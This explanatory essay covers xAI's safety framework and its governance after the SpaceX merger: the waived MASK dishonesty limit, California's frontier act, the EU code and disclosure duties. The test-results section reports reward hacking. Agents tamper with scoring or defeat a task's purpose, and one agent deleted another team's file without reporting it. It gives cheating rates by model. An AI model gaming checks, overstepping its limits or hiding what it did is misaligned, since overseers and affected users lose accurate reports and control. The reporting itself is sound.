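In a safety framework, an AI company describes the severe harms its models might cause, how it will test for them and what it will do if a test goes badly. xAI published one in August 2025 and updated it on 30 December, shortly before California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect. In the new version, xAI (2025) says that the framework complies with the act.

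xAI had already disregarded its earlier framework. It had set a limit of 50% on MASK, a test of how often a model lies under pressure. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* on the forum LessWrong. xAI replied that this model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The first point has some force, since a weak model can do less damage. But a company that can waive its own limit on the day of a release has not limited itself very much.

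California's act makes this kind of waiver riskier. A large frontier developer must now follow the framework it publishes, review it at least once a year and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The AI division earned $1 million about every 18 minutes in the third quarter, so publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

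The act applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. xAI and X exceeded that threshold without SpaceX, so the merger did not create xAI's obligations under the act and could not have removed them.

In July 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that gives companies a recognized way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter commits xAI to assess severe risks, report on its models to the EU's AI Office and notify the office of serious incidents. xAI did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the act's requirements on those subjects. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the act with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million,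 whichever is higher.

| Obligation | Who took it on | Who most likely holds it now | Date of the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | xAI | The X.AI company that develops Grok, under its new name | 30 December 2025 |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | xAI | The same company | July 2025 |
| California's frontier AI act | Whoever trains the model | The same company, and SpaceX if it directs the training | In force since January 2026 |

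The December framework and the EU signature both predate the merger and use the name xAI. California requires a yearly review of the framework, so the next one is due by the end of December 2026. That would be a natural time to explain who at SpaceX now decides whether a model is safe to release.

The new name could matter slightly under the EU's AI Act, which places its duties on the "provider", defined partly as the company that puts a model on the market under its own name or trademark. SpaceX now sells Grok under a name that begins with "SpaceX", so regulators could argue that the parent is a provider too. They would still have to address the fact that a subsidiary develops the model.

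### How Grok behaves in tests

The division's own results are reassuring. In the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, xAI reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). xAI had also let outside testers try an early version. Deutscher reports that SpaceX claimed records for Grok 4.7 on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and hacking, respectively.

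The independent evidence on how Grok treats honest requests is much worse. In December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of 17 safety tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent makes its work look successful without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's design. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, defeating the purpose of a task or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up space on a shared system deleted a file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

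| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Grok 4.7 came second to last of 20 models, below several with freely downloadable weights, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Chance might move its score by several points but cannot explain a gap of 50. Nor does Grok's age, since Claude Opus 5.5 also came out in September.

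Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI won this test, so it would be good to see another group repeat it. The scenarios give agents opportunities to cheat, so the result does not mean Grok cheats on half of its ordinary work. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which suggests that a developer can change this behavior a lot from one model to the next.

The good and bad results are compatible because LatchBio and HackerBench test whether Grok refuses people with bad intentions, while Gray Swan tests how it behaves when the user's intentions are ordinary. Its behavior with ordinary users matters more as SpaceX moves toward agents such as Grok Bot and Grok Build, which can change a customer's files with little supervision. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a worry that such a model would also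 behave badly when more is at stake. InternetUA cites an Anthropic study from August that supports this worry, in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

In December 2025, before the merger, the Future of Life Institute rated AI companies on safety and gave xAI a D, compared with a C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute is the nonprofit behind the 2023 call for a pause in AI development, which Musk signed.

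These events don't show what effect the merger itself had. The image affair, the Memphis turbines and the broken limit on dishonesty all came before it. Grok 4.7 came afterwards, but SpaceX had also lost many of xAI's researchers, brought in Cursor's and trained the model for longer with reinforcement learning, which can reward cheating if the scoring has flaws. Any of these changes could have affected the result, and an independent xAI might have made the same choices.

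### Whether a stock market listing made the division more accountable

Outsiders know much more about the AI division than they did when xAI was private, because SpaceX must publish quarterly results and tell investors about risks and lawsuits important enough to affect their decisions. Without those rules, the public might not know how much money SpaceX has reserved for lawsuits or how heavily it depends on Anthropic. A company that misleads investors about such things risks SEC action and shareholder lawsuits.

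These rules protect investors, however, and do little for people whose photos Grok altered. They also allow a company to leave out problems too small to matter to its shareholders. A $300 million penalty would have equaled 9% of the AI segment's revenue in 2025 but less than 2% of SpaceX's. As SpaceX grows, it can leave more of the division's problems out of its reports.

Musk holds about 82% of the votes, so shareholders who dislike what they read can do little about it. His control also makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from having a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to set executives' pay and nominate directors. SpaceX told investors that it would use these exemptions.

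Shareholder lawsuits are another possible check. In Delaware, shareholders can sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a company's most important risks. SpaceX is a Texas company, and The D&O Diary notes that Texas has not adopted identical standards, although the principle that boards should monitor such risks still applies. A board that knows about the image investigations and the turbine suits would find it hard to claim it had no warning.

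Listing has made the division more open without giving outsiders much more power over it. SpaceX disclosed in its third-quarter report that it was evaluating a possible combination with Tesla. Because Tesla is also listed, its shareholders could expect a vote and an independent review, which xAI's private merger did not require. SpaceX's shareholders might also vote, but Musk could decide the result of that vote alone.
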